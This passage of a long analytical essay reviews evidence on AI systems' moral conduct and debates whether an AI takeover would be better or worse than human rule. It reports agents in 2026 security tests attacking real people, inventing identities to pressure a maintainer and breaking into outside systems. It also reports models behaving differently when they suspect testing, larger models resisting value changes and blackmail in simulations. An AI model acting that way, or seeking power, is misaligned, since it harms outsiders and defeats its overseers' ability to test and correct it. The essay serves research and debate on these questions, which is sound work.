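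The animals in the game were simulated, and a person playing it might run over every pig without hesitation. The models were told to treat the shift as real, but the study had no human players for comparison. The high kill rates are therefore less worrying than how easily the moral instruction stopped working. Adding four lines about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals, raised Sonnet 5's kill rate from about 3% to 18% and Gemini's from about 4% to 39%. Haiku's rose from 4.5% to 94.3% when it ran without step-by-step reasoning. The moral instruction also did not stop the models from stealing a neighbour's corn, perhaps because the game never paused for them to make a decision about it.

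Four models took both the booking test and the tractor test. Among them, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first in one and last in the other, which suggests that a model that is considerate towards animals in one setting may not be in another.

### Training in concern for animals

Developers could also try to build in concern for animals during training, so that it would not depend on the instructions. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on a few thousand artificial documents, such as institutional reports, in which capable AI systems considered animals' welfare as a normal part of doing good work. The documents never stated that the model ought to care about animals.

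On ANIMA, a set of 26 questions about the treatment of animals, the model trained on documents scored 77%, while a model trained on questions with compassionate answers scored 40%. The documents also made the first model more compassionate towards humans, whom they did not discuss. However, the comparison was uneven because the first model was trained on about 27 times as much relevant text. The same Gemini model wrote the documents and graded the answers, so its grades may have favoured answers in its own style.

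The advantage disappeared after 5,000 further training examples unrelated to animals. Commercial developers use far more examples at this stage, although they could also use far more documents. By contrast, the Californian students who heard one talk about meat were still eating less of it three years later.

### Altruism that requires no action

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares four models with people on the same problems. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the first study, in which the models and 285 Americans considered 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the good of a group. The models gave altruistic answers to the group problems more often than the people did.

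Most of that extra altruism came from cases in which the altruistic option was to carry on as before. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. For example, they would nearly always advise someone to stay in a job he hates if doing so helps many people.

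The models also tended to answer "no". The researchers asked whether it would be wrong to do something, and then whether it would be wrong not to do it. A consistent adviser should give the same advice under either wording. The change in wording shifted human answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and those of the four models by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

To find the source of these biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained only to predict text and the version further trained on data from psychology experiments had neither bias. The version trained as a chatbot had both, so the training meant to make the model behave well probably introduced them. An adviser that prefers to leave things alone might have recommended in 1780 that the slave trade continue. This preference is a serious fault if Evan Williams is right that every society is probably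 committing some great wrong.

Not all models have the bias towards inaction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports what two OpenAI models advised when researchers asked each of them 1,000 times about a runaway trolley. The o1-mini model advised pulling a lever to divert the trolley, which would kill one person, in 99% of its answers, and GPT-4o did so in 42%. For pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, the figures were 40% and 0%.

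Small changes in wording can affect test results as much as the choice of model. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found that models broadly share people's preferences for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets, though the models' preferences tended to be more extreme. But *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) showed that models' answers to such questions could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. Their warning applies to any test that relies on one wording, including some of the tests of speciesism.

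### The value of one life and of a million

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had AI models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then calculated how much value each model implicitly placed on each outcome. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, it may deny valuing one country's people above another's. GPT-4o is an American product, so it had not simply copied the usual human preference for one's own country.

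The value that models placed on a number of lives, N, often closely followed the curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where a and b are constants for each group of people. On this curve, going from one life to ten adds as much value as going from 100,000 to a million. If a model applied this curve to gambles, it would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and taking an even chance of saving 10,000 people or one, even though the gamble would save about 5,000 people on average.

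A logarithm eventually rises more slowly than the power curve n^a for any positive a, so these models may be even less sensitive to very large numbers than many people are. They would still always choose to save more people from the same group, while human donors who see one appeal at a time often don't. The danger is in trade-offs with other goods. A model that followed the logarithmic curve would give the difference between a million deaths and a billion the same weight as the difference between one death and a thousand, and an unrelated benefit could easily outweigh it.

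### Responsibility in teams of agents

Many AI systems might share the work of running an AI-directed future, and a group can behave worse than its members would alone. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams were better at reaching business goals but less aligned.

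In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 would cost $1,445 on average. The agents therefore had to decide how many deaths to accept to save money.

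A team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, caught fewer cases than a single agent running on the same model. The gap was about 59 percentage points, so the team missed 16 to 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two slightly less capable models and no more than about 5 for the two least capable. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task, so more capable models did not reliably make worse teams.

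Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have long studied in human bystanders. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe. When they noticed a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's job. Some of this behavior is sensible, since developers train agents to keep to their assigned work, and an agent that rewrites its colleagues' code can also do damage.

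Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them. A civilisation run by conscientious AI systems could still neglect some group of victims if no system had the job of looking after them.

### Attacks on real people and organisations

The most direct evidence of harmful conduct came from 2026 tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how well models could carry out cyberattacks. On 28 July, AISI staff noticed unusual data transfers and discovered that agents had been acting against real people and organisations without permission (*Incident Report*, 2026). Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source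 project and had invented online identities to put pressure on its maintainer. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that AISI reviewed 122 runs involving seven models and found 19 cases.

AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off some of their safeguards, so the incidents are better evidence of how the models used the moral knowledge they had than of how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use. In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about the most serious case, which involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

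In September, Anthropic described four other incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Testers had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet, and the models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

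Ignorance partly excuses the models in Anthropic's cases, because the testers had misinformed them. It does not explain the replays, in which the model had been told correctly who the target was. There the model acted against its own judgement, like shoppers who condemn factory farming but buy the meat. The shoppers benefit from cheaper meat, though, while the model seems to have gained only progress on its task.

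### Good manners, test awareness and power

Considerate answers and conduct may show only which behaviour a model's developer rewarded. Models that spared animals in the cornfield had read that morality counted towards their score, and they often reasoned that a moral agent would spare the animals. They may have been aiming for a good score, or the instruction may have led them to take into account that the animals mattered. Their written reasoning fits both explanations.

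Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In the cornfield, Sonnet 5's rate fell from 19% to 10% when the instructions said the shift was an evaluation, and to 0.6% when they said the treatment of animals would be scored. Haiku responded only to the second message. An audit of 3,120 transcripts from the booking test found no evidence that models had recognised it as a test, though a model could do so without writing it down. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so the drop in attacks may be due to better values or just to better recognition of tests.

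None of these models held the kind of power that would matter in an AI-directed future. They were assistants following other people's instructions, usually for a few minutes or hours, and a system that set its own goals might behave quite differently. Power corrupted honest leaders in Samuel Bendahan's experiments, and it might also corrupt an AI that behaves well as a travel agent. Researchers can give an AI vast power only in simulations, which it may recognise. Models also change so much between generations that results for GPT-4o are weak evidence about a model from 2026 and even weaker evidence about one from 2050.

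### Whether training can select the values people profess

People often fail to act on their ideals because they are hungry, frightened or jealous. Heylighen argues that language models lack the drives to survive and compete that natural selection gave living things. Their goals come from users' requests, and they absorb human values from the text they learn from. If he is right, training could give models human ideals without much of what stops people from living up to them.

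Some of the test results support this hope. When morality was mentioned, the share of animals that five models drove over fell by more than 80 percentage points. The lesson on the ethics of eating meat changed students' purchases far less, although the students were giving up real food, while the models were giving up only imaginary fuel. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force. It also found that a model became less politically biased after it was retrained to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly.

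Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, doubt that training can cleanly separate human ideals from human conduct. They draw on Alan Fiske's theory that people relate to one another through sharing, rank, balanced exchange and prices. Human writing is full of cooperation, but also of unequal treaties, debt traps and threats that worked. In their view, rewarding polite answers makes the cooperative patterns more likely without removing the others, which can return when the stakes are high or something threatens the model's continued operation. They cite simulated tests in which models resorted to blackmail.

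Heylighen may be right that models have no evolved urge to dominate, but they can still imitate people who do, and the agents in AISI's tests harmed outsiders without needing one. Sornette and colleagues better explain why good conduct gives way under pressure. However, their claim that developers can never fully eliminate coercive behaviour goes beyond the evidence, and they accept that constraints reduce the risk in many situations. The moral instruction in the cornfield was fragile and the effects of the compassion training were short-lived, but both interventions were rather light. A developer that rewarded good conduct throughout training might do much better.

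To train a model to act on its stated values, a developer would have to reward its conduct as well as its words. Raters who read answers can select for models that express good values, but rewards for finished tasks favour models that finish them. The developer would sometimes have to reward a model for leaving a task undone or for disappointing a customer who wanted to see a bullfight. Companies that sell AI agents have commercial reasons to avoid this, much as egg producers had commercial reasons to keep hens in cages.

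Even a model successfully trained to hold the values people profess today would inherit the mistakes in those values. A model trained to live up to Roman ideals perfectly would have treated slavery as acceptable. Modern developers can retrain a model when they discover a mistake, which is far easier than reforming a society, but they may not always be able to. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models were more averse to having their values changed, though it found no sign that current models actively resist.

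## Estimates comparing human-directed and AI-directed futures

A bad human record favours AI control only if AI systems would do better. Nobody has observed an AI-directed future, so writers who compare it with a human-directed one argue from how developers train AI, what kind of person or system would seize power, and what they think makes a future good. Some slightly prefer an AI takeover to a takeover by one person, while others expect an AI takeover to destroy nearly everything worth having.

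The case for accepting AI control needs three premises besides humanity's record. First, the AI systems would have to bring about something valuable, either through their goals or because their own lives went well. Second, the particular systems that gained control would have to be better than the people they replaced, and the average system's good behaviour does not establish this. Third, the value of the future would have to depend on how much good it contains, regardless of who enjoys it.

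### Which AI systems would be good successors

In 2018 Paul Christiano objected to the view that people should be happy for their AI descendants, whatever those descendants choose to do. He thought the view came from comparing AI to children, and that comparing AI to corporations would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo could spread through space pursuing its own equivalent of profit, and the result might be worthless.

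Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, but he thought an unaligned AI could still use its power well. His best guess was that the most important question in moral philosophy was which AIs would make good successors. Unlike most moral questions, it can't wait until people have powerful AI safely under control, because a handover to AI might come first and be permanent.

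He illustrated the idea with a deliberately implausible plan. Researchers simulate an Earth until it evolves a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, test whether its members are nice, and then hand that civilisation the real world. Nice here means that they would give simulated strangers the same chance rather than risk extinction. One commenter replied that predicting how an alien society would behave with real power might be as hard as aligning an AI. The test also has to exclude civilisations that would hand control to anyone, since choosing one of those amounts to choosing a stranger at random.

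The plan shows how an AI could be good without being obedient, but it offers little guidance about the systems developers are building, because those systems did not evolve in societies of their own. Christiano also held that an AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences. If an AI wanted to fill space with some kind of object, and the objects happened to be conscious, he expected that future to contain little value, because nobody in it would be trying to make those lives good.

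### Barnett's case that misaligned AI may be no worse

Matthew Barnett is more sympathetic to misaligned AI. In 2024 he assessed it by total utilitarianism, which holds that the best future is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. Many longtermists have used this standard to argue that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important. Barnett pointed out that an AI that wiped out humanity, unlike an asteroid, would probably leave behind a civilisation of its own, and that total utilitarianism gives human goals no special weight.

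Whether that civilisation would contain any wellbeing depends partly on whether its members are conscious. Barnett thinks they may well be. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a simple flatworm, so consciousness has apparently evolved more than once. Most scientific theories also explain consciousness by how a brain processes information, and a computer might process information in the same way. The best reply is that evolution worked under constraints that AI developers do not face. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pain and pleasure may be a solution to that problem. Developers can adjust a model in a training process separate from its use, so it may never need to feel anything.

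Barnett also expects misaligned AIs to have fairly familiar goals because they learn from human writing. They might fail to do what people want and still share human concepts of happiness, fairness and beauty. But Barnett accepts that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it.

Barnett's last premise is that people are not very utilitarian. He argues that few want to create happy lives beyond those of their own children, and that they breed other conscious beings mostly for food. Most would rather preserve wild habitats than replace them with data centres full of happy minds. An AI without these preferences could do better by the utilitarian standard. Barnett also expects people with aligned AI to spend mainly on their own consumption. Whether their AI workers were conscious would then depend on which kind was cheaper, as it would under misaligned AI.

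He concluded that, for a total utilitarian, alignment research has very uncertain value and may be roughly neutral. He did not argue that people should welcome a takeover, and he considers alignment clearly valuable to anyone who cares about people alive today or about the survival of the human species. He himself gives a good deal of weight to people alive today.

### Whether anyone has to aim at value

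Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Barnett had concentrated on the wrong part of the economy. Minds designed to have excellent lives could contain far more wellbeing, for the same energy, than workers who happen to be conscious. If people devoted 1% of their resources to creating such lives, and this produced 1,000 times as much wellbeing per unit of resources as everything else they did, that 1% would account for about 91% of all wellbeing (10 ÷ 10.99). Ordinary selfishness would matter little to the comparison because it would waste resources in both futures. The result would depend on how large and how thoughtful the altruistic minority was.

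Greenblatt expects thoughtful people to converge, after reflection, on something fairly close to his own utilitarian views. He expects less convergence from AIs, because current training gives them complicated and slightly distorted goals. Barnett answers that an AI creates as much value by selfishly giving itself intense happiness as by giving it to someone else. He sees no strong reason to expect a larger altruistic minority among humans than among AIs.

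Rohin Shah, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, offered a simple model of why a utilitarian should still prefer human control. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humanity holds 1,000 of them, including yours. If humans give each of their sets equal influence, yours gets a thousandth of the total. If an AI instead draws 1,000 sets at random from the million, yours has a one in a thousand chance of being included, and even then it gets only a thousandth of the influence. Its average share is therefore a millionth, a thousand times less than under human control.

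The model assumes that the AI draws its values at random, which Barnett disputes with his point about human writing. He also observed that the next generation of humans will have somewhat different values, and few people regard that as a catastrophe. Shah replied that future people will still share far more with him than an AI would, including pleasure, pain and empathy, which he thinks help explain why anyone is a utilitarian. Shah's argument seems stronger on this point. Even if AIs learn every human moral concept, people have an additional reason to care about suffering because they know what it feels like.

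### Comparing only those who would seize power

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought compares an AI takeover with a takeover by one person or a small group using AI, not with democracy. Davidson argues that AI systems will, on average, live up to human moral standards better than people do. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from subtler forms of both. Developers can choose what behavior to reward in AI, and can monitor a system's conduct and even its reasoning much more closely than any society monitors its members. He accepts that this may be hard once AI is more capable than the people checking it.

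But comparing averages is a mistake, because an average person or AI system would not seize power. Suppose we could score the values of people and AI systems, with higher scores for those that would use the cosmic endowment better. Suppose also that the scores are normally distributed and that only those scoring below 40 would seize power.

| | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 50 | 60 |
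| Standard deviation | 10 | 30 |
| Share scoring below 40 | 16% | 25% |
| Mean score of those below 40 | 35 | 22 |

AI systems score better than people on average for their values, but the AI systems that seize power score worse than the people who do. People's values are fairly familiar, so even those who seize power rarely score far below the threshold at which someone would do so. Nobody knows much about the values of future AI systems, so their scores vary much more, and some of those below the threshold are terrible.

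Davidson uses a similar picture but says it is not quite right, because whether someone seizes power depends less on what they ultimately want than on their respect for law, property and other people's freedom. For an AI, it depends largely on corrigibility, its willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. An AI that badly wanted to end suffering could have as strong a reason to take over as one that wanted to cause it. A takeover would therefore show that training in corrigibility had failed, but would be only moderate evidence that training in good values had failed too.

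To account for this in the example, suppose that the least restrained 16% of humans and 25% of AI systems would seize power, and that restraint has a correlation of only 0.3 with good values in both groups. Those who seize power then have a mean score of about 45 among humans and 49 among AI systems. Humans score higher if the correlation is above about 0.44. Selection among humans could be much stronger, because very few people will ever have a chance to rule the world. If only the least restrained person in a million would succeed, the human score falls to about 35, even with a correlation of 0.3.

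### Why Davidson leans towards AI

Davidson thinks an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, partly because a human with malevolent traits might want revenge or enjoy cruelty. An AI with strange goals would not have these desires, and developers will try not to encourage them. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to be competent enough to handle threats and dangerous technologies without disastrous mistakes. He considers this very important, although a human ruler who followed AI advice could do equally well.

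Davidson's strongest doubt is about how developers will train future systems. His optimism is based on systems that developers mostly rewarded for being helpful, honest and harmless. But internet text is running out, and developers increasingly train models on automated tasks such as writing software. Such training could produce a desire to make progress every minute and an aversion to anything unnecessary. An AI with those drives might turn most of space into something productive but pointless. Davidson still expects some kindness to survive, more in a system trained for counselling or teaching than in one trained for engineering or logistics. He suggests training software agents in virtual companies, where they would deal with colleagues and customers and sometimes receive feedback on how they behaved.

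After Davidson wrote, developers moved a long way towards task-based training. During security tests in 2026, AI models carried out attacks that fit his worry better than his hope, because the models pursued their tasks at other people's expense without any sign of malice.

### Objections to Davidson's comparison

Commenters on the Forethought essay thought it was right only if alignment is fairly easy, in which case an AI that took over might be almost as considerate as today's chatbots. If alignment is hard, good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good values, because a capable system with any long-term goal would have reason to behave well until it could take over.

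An AI takeover would be evidence that alignment was hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that the chance of a takeover is 5% if it is easy and 50% if it is hard. After a takeover, the probability that alignment was hard is about 91%. If the AI's values would score 50 in the easy case and 0 in the hard one, their expected score after a takeover is about 4.5. Davidson's description of AI is true mostly in cases where no takeover happens. Another commenter replied that people working on alignment should compare barely failing with barely succeeding, and that an AI that developers almost managed to align might keep many human values.

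Davidson and one critic also disagreed about whether AI goals would be recognisable to people. Davidson expects humans and AI systems to divide the world into similar concepts. The critic pointed to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produced good results in training but differs from the one its developers intended. Another commenter answered that such systems fail to learn the intended goal, but do not necessarily learn goals that people could not describe. The critic conceded the point. In simple cases, researchers can usually work out what a system learned, such as identifying rulers instead of tumours, but the critic expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to interpret.

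A human ruler's clearest advantage over an AI is a lower risk of human extinction. Almost nobody wants to eliminate humanity, and most of the things people want, from love to obedience, involve other people. One commenter doubted that this would protect anyone, arguing that a dictator with advanced technology could replace his subjects with funnier, more attractive and more loyal AI companions, and that historical conquerors spared people partly because they needed them. Survival would still matter, because people living under a tyrant might one day regain their freedom.

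A human ruler might also care little about distant places. One commenter imagined a future that is terrible near the dictator but better in galaxies he never sees. One objection was that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would send probes to collect energy everywhere, leaving no room for independent societies. If so, even a ruler with petty desires could waste most of the cosmic endowment.

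### Goals that hold nothing of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. They reject the idea that concern for AI minds is a reason to accept a takeover. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe their values as cosmopolitan. They care about minds of any kind, including silicon minds with values very unlike theirs, and want humanity to build such minds someday.

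They argue that most possible minds would not care whether we flourish, even if we cared whether they did. Many different goals could produce good behaviour in training, and few of them include wanting other beings to flourish. An AI with any other goal could use more matter and energy to pursue it, so it would have a reason to take everything within reach and prevent rival civilisations from arising. Someone who values variety should therefore not give total power to a mind that doesn't value it.

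Soares illustrates this with a parable. An engineer is sure that an AI's goals will be complex and finds this reassuring. The AI escapes, burns every human and every alien child for fuel, and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are complex, since no two puppets ever say the same thing, but they have no audience. The AI never had feelings, and it dismantled itself long ago to free more resources for puppets.

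Barnett's best answer is that a universe shaped by an odd goal could still contain conscious beings. People take conscious pleasure in owning expensive watches, and an AI could similarly enjoy making paperclips. If minds sophisticated enough to run a civilisation are usually conscious, a future devoted to puppets might still contain many satisfied puppet-makers. The parable assumes that unconscious machinery would be more efficient. If so, competition or careful planning would remove the conscious puppet-makers, but nobody yet knows enough about consciousness to say whether the assumption is right.

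The claim about most possible minds is not enough on its own, because developers do not choose a mind at random, and training on human writing makes some goals much more likely than others. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires that training leave so many options open that good outcomes remain very unlikely. They believe this, but evidence from current systems cannot settle it. They also reject the choice between human supremacy and a hasty handover, since people could delay building superintelligence until they understood it much better. They would consider a civilisation locked into present-day human values a terrible outcome too.

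### Hendrycks's attack on utilitarian reasoning

Someone could think that an AI-directed future would contain far more happiness and still refuse to let AI replace humanity. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, defends this position in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He argues that total utilitarianism becomes dangerous once AI systems might be sentient, and that too many of the people building them find it convincing.

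Hendrycks starts from utilitarianism's impartiality between species. If AI systems could get more pleasure from each unit of energy than humans can, giving them everything would maximise total wellbeing. Philosophers have long used an imaginary being of this kind, the utility monster, as an objection to utilitarianism, and Hendrycks thinks AI could make it real. He criticises a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom for considering a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%, which he compares to living in a terrarium. That comparison is odd if a billion galaxies are within reach, since humans would get 100,000 of them. It is fairer to worry, as he does, that people who had to choose between a guaranteed human share and a much happier universe might give up the guarantee.

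In Hendrycks's main scenario, the public votes to limit AI's power, and AI company employees who regard this as a terrible loss for future AI minds release systems that can overrule the vote. The scenario does not require anyone at the companies to want human extinction. Hendrycks cites a guess by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AI will be morally superior, and that another 5% would accept it because AI will be fitter to survive. These figures are one person's impressions. Much of Hendrycks's other evidence about particular companies consists of friendships, marriages and links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Such ties show little about what anyone would do in his scenario.

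He would like the government to eventually block utilitarian influence in AI companies, and offers a theory called Eigenism as an alternative. According to Eigenism, people should care more about those more closely connected to them, so parents may favour their own children and humans may favour humans.

In the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, one commenter objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he and most people dislike where it leads, and that slave owners could have rejected it for the same reason. Another reported that a table in the Eigenism paper gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. A third pointed out that even someone who wants a universe of happy AIs has to solve alignment first, because a misaligned AI would pursue its own goal rather than anyone's wellbeing.

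Much of humanity's moral record consists of people caring about those close to them and neglecting foreigners, animals and anyone else at a distance. Eigenism can hardly treat this neglect as a serious fault, because it endorses weaker concern for distant beings, although Hendrycks allows for compassion towards strangers. His case against replacement does not depend on eigenism, however. It is enough to believe that people have a right not to be killed or ruled without their consent, even if total happiness would rise.

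### Whether human expansion would be good at all

Several writers have tried to estimate the value of a future in which humanity keeps control and spreads through space. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued in 2018 that reducing the risk of extinction is good in expectation according to most moral views that judge actions by their results. They first projected the present mix of humans, farmed animals and wild animals into space. This future had positive value when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, but negative value when they used the square root of that number.

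A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and an insect might have 100,000. Suppose a future world has 100,000 insects for every person. The insects together count for about 12% as much as the person if weighted by neuron count, but about 108 times as much if weighted by the square root of neuron count. If human lives are good and insect lives are bad, the choice of formula alone can determine whether the world is worth creating, and no experiment shows which formula is right.

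Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about what future people will want. Future people's values could be similar to the ones we would hold after careful reflection, unrelated to them, or exactly opposite. Opposite values seem much less likely than the other two, because there are countless ways to differ from someone but only one way to want the reverse. Powerful people with similar values would create a lot of good, while those with unrelated values would mostly create things that are neither good nor bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that side effects weaken this argument, since people created factory farming even though hardly anyone wants chickens to suffer.

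They also considered what would happen without humans. Aliens or a misaligned AI might colonise the same region of space, and they think people with roughly human values would be better than an AI with arbitrary ones under nearly every moral view. This should make pessimists about humanity somewhat more willing to prevent extinction, because the replacement could be worse.

In a 2021 critique, Anthony DiGiovanni questioned whether happiness can make up for extreme suffering. If it always can, then a world of people with wonderful lives and no pain is worse than one with any number of tortured people, provided the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. DiGiovanni thinks avoiding this conclusion is a good reason to give suffering special weight. His opponents can reply that such views also have repellent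 implications, such as that one life of agony could outweigh a galaxy of happy lives.

His second objection is that good futures may be harder to create than bad ones. Many longtermists believe that a very good life requires friendship, knowledge, freedom and many other things together, while intense pain is terrible by itself. A future that meets only some of these requirements could therefore contain a lot of suffering and little that they value.

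In one calculation, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated how much good humans might do by relieving suffering that already exists elsewhere in the universe, assuming that future people would spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on opposite ones. DiGiovanni thought 10 times was the most one could justify, and that change alone reversed the result. He tentatively suggested that misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering in space than humans would. He still argued strongly against trying to make extinction more likely, partly because of moral uncertainty and the importance of cooperating with people who have other values.

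### What Anthis's totals mean

In 2022, Jacy Reese Anthis tried to list every major consideration, and came up with six arguments that human expansion would be good, six that it would be bad and eleven that could go either way. The favourable ones include historical progress and the benefits of cooperation, and the unfavourable ones include humanity's treatment of animals and the use of torture as a threat. Anthis scored each argument and added up the scores in several ways, using his own numbers and other people's. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. It was almost never highly positive.

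These percentages describe how often different ways of scoring and adding up the arguments gave each result, not how likely the future is to be good or bad. If most of the methods share a mistake, their agreement is weak evidence. The arguments also overlap. Progress in human rights supports both "people have improved" and "people mostly intend good things", so someone who gives it full weight under both headings counts it twice.

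How the scores are added matters as much as the scores themselves. Suppose three arguments for expansion each score 2 and one argument against it scores 5. Simple addition gives a total of +1. But if each extra point makes an argument ten times as important, the three favourable arguments are worth 300 together and the unfavourable one is worth 100,000, so the total is strongly negative. Anthis used both linear and logarithmic scales and warned readers not to trust the numbers much. His list is more useful for identifying which judgement someone's conclusion depends on than for reaching a conclusion.

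On a separate point, Anthis argues convincingly that the option to decide later whether to spread through space gives little comfort to anyone who expects our descendants to choose badly. People sometimes cite that option as a reason for humanity to survive in any case, since wiser descendants could make the decision. Brauner and Grosse-Holz made a similar concession, because in the worst futures the people or systems in charge would not use the option well.

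### The narrow target

A future can avoid all these horrors and still fall far short of what was possible. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a society of about a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like. There is no war, science flourishes, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Most people would call this a utopia, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a single moral mistake might have kept it from achieving most of the value within its reach.

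One possible mistake is leaving space empty, which wastes nearly all potential value if each additional happy life is as valuable as the last. A society might also fill the galaxies with lives that are pleasant but much less good than they could be. If value grows in proportion to resources, the best use of a galaxy may be many times better than the usual one, so people who aren't looking for the best use will probably miss it.

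The obvious reply is that value may level off, so that a billion flourishing worlds are hardly better than a thousand. A comfortable society could then come close to the maximum value without much effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that a near-best future can still be hard to reach on such views. If the value of good things levels off but the harm of bad things keeps adding up, a vast civilisation could cancel out all its good by devoting a tiny share of its resources to something terrible.

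Their argument affects which improvements are worth pursuing. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival and, if it survives, would achieve 10% of the value of the best possible future. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while making the future ideal if humanity survives would raise it to 80%. Critics can fairly object that nobody knows how to make the future ideal, and that 10% of an astronomically good future would still be wonderful.

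The narrowness of the target is not a reason to prefer AI, because an AI with partly good values could miss it as easily as people could, and might then have nobody to correct it. MacAskill and Moorhouse see more hope in trade between groups that want different things. A group that loves nature on Earth and a group that wants happy minds in distant galaxies could each get nearly everything they want, but only if both have some bargaining power.

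### How the ranking changes

People who ask whether humans or AI would do better are often comparing different pairs of futures. The table below gives invented amounts of happiness and suffering for four futures. The last two columns show happiness minus suffering, first with equal weights and then with suffering counted ten times as much.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Equal weight | Suffering × 10 |
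|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad human control | 20 | 3 | 17 | −10 |
| One human ruler | 10 | 5 | 5 | −40 |
| AI with partly good values | 30 | 2 | 28 | 10 |
| AI with alien goals | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −5 |

With equal weights, alien AI ranks last of the four futures because it produces almost nothing. When suffering counts ten times as much, it moves to second place, ahead of broad human control. That result depends on an AI with alien goals creating few suffering minds. An AI that found pain useful for controlling its workers, and had no sympathy for them, could create more suffering than any human society.

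If an AI took over, people could not choose which of the last two rows followed. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the AI would have partly good values and a 60% chance that its goals would be alien. At equal weights, AI takeover then scores 10.9 on average, compared with 5 for a single human ruler and 17 for broad human control. The chance of partly good values would have to exceed about 19% for AI takeover to score higher than the single ruler, and about 61% for it to score higher than broad control. Davidson and his opponents could therefore agree about everything in the table and still seem to disagree, if he is comparing AI with a dictator and they are comparing it with a democracy.

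The table also leaves out whether people alive today would survive. If an AI takeover would kill everyone, people who think those deaths are bad in themselves should subtract a large amount from both AI rows, and Hendrycks would say that no amount of happiness could make up for the killing. Broad human control would then rank first, unless suffering counted for so much that every human future was worse than an empty universe.

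The choice between a human ruler and an AI matters most for measures that make one less likely but the other more likely. Strict central control of AI research might reduce the risk of an AI takeover but leave a few officials or executives with the means to seize power. Other measures reduce both risks. One commenter on Davidson's essay gave the example of protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, because good security makes it harder for a would-be dictator to steal a powerful model and for the model to escape.
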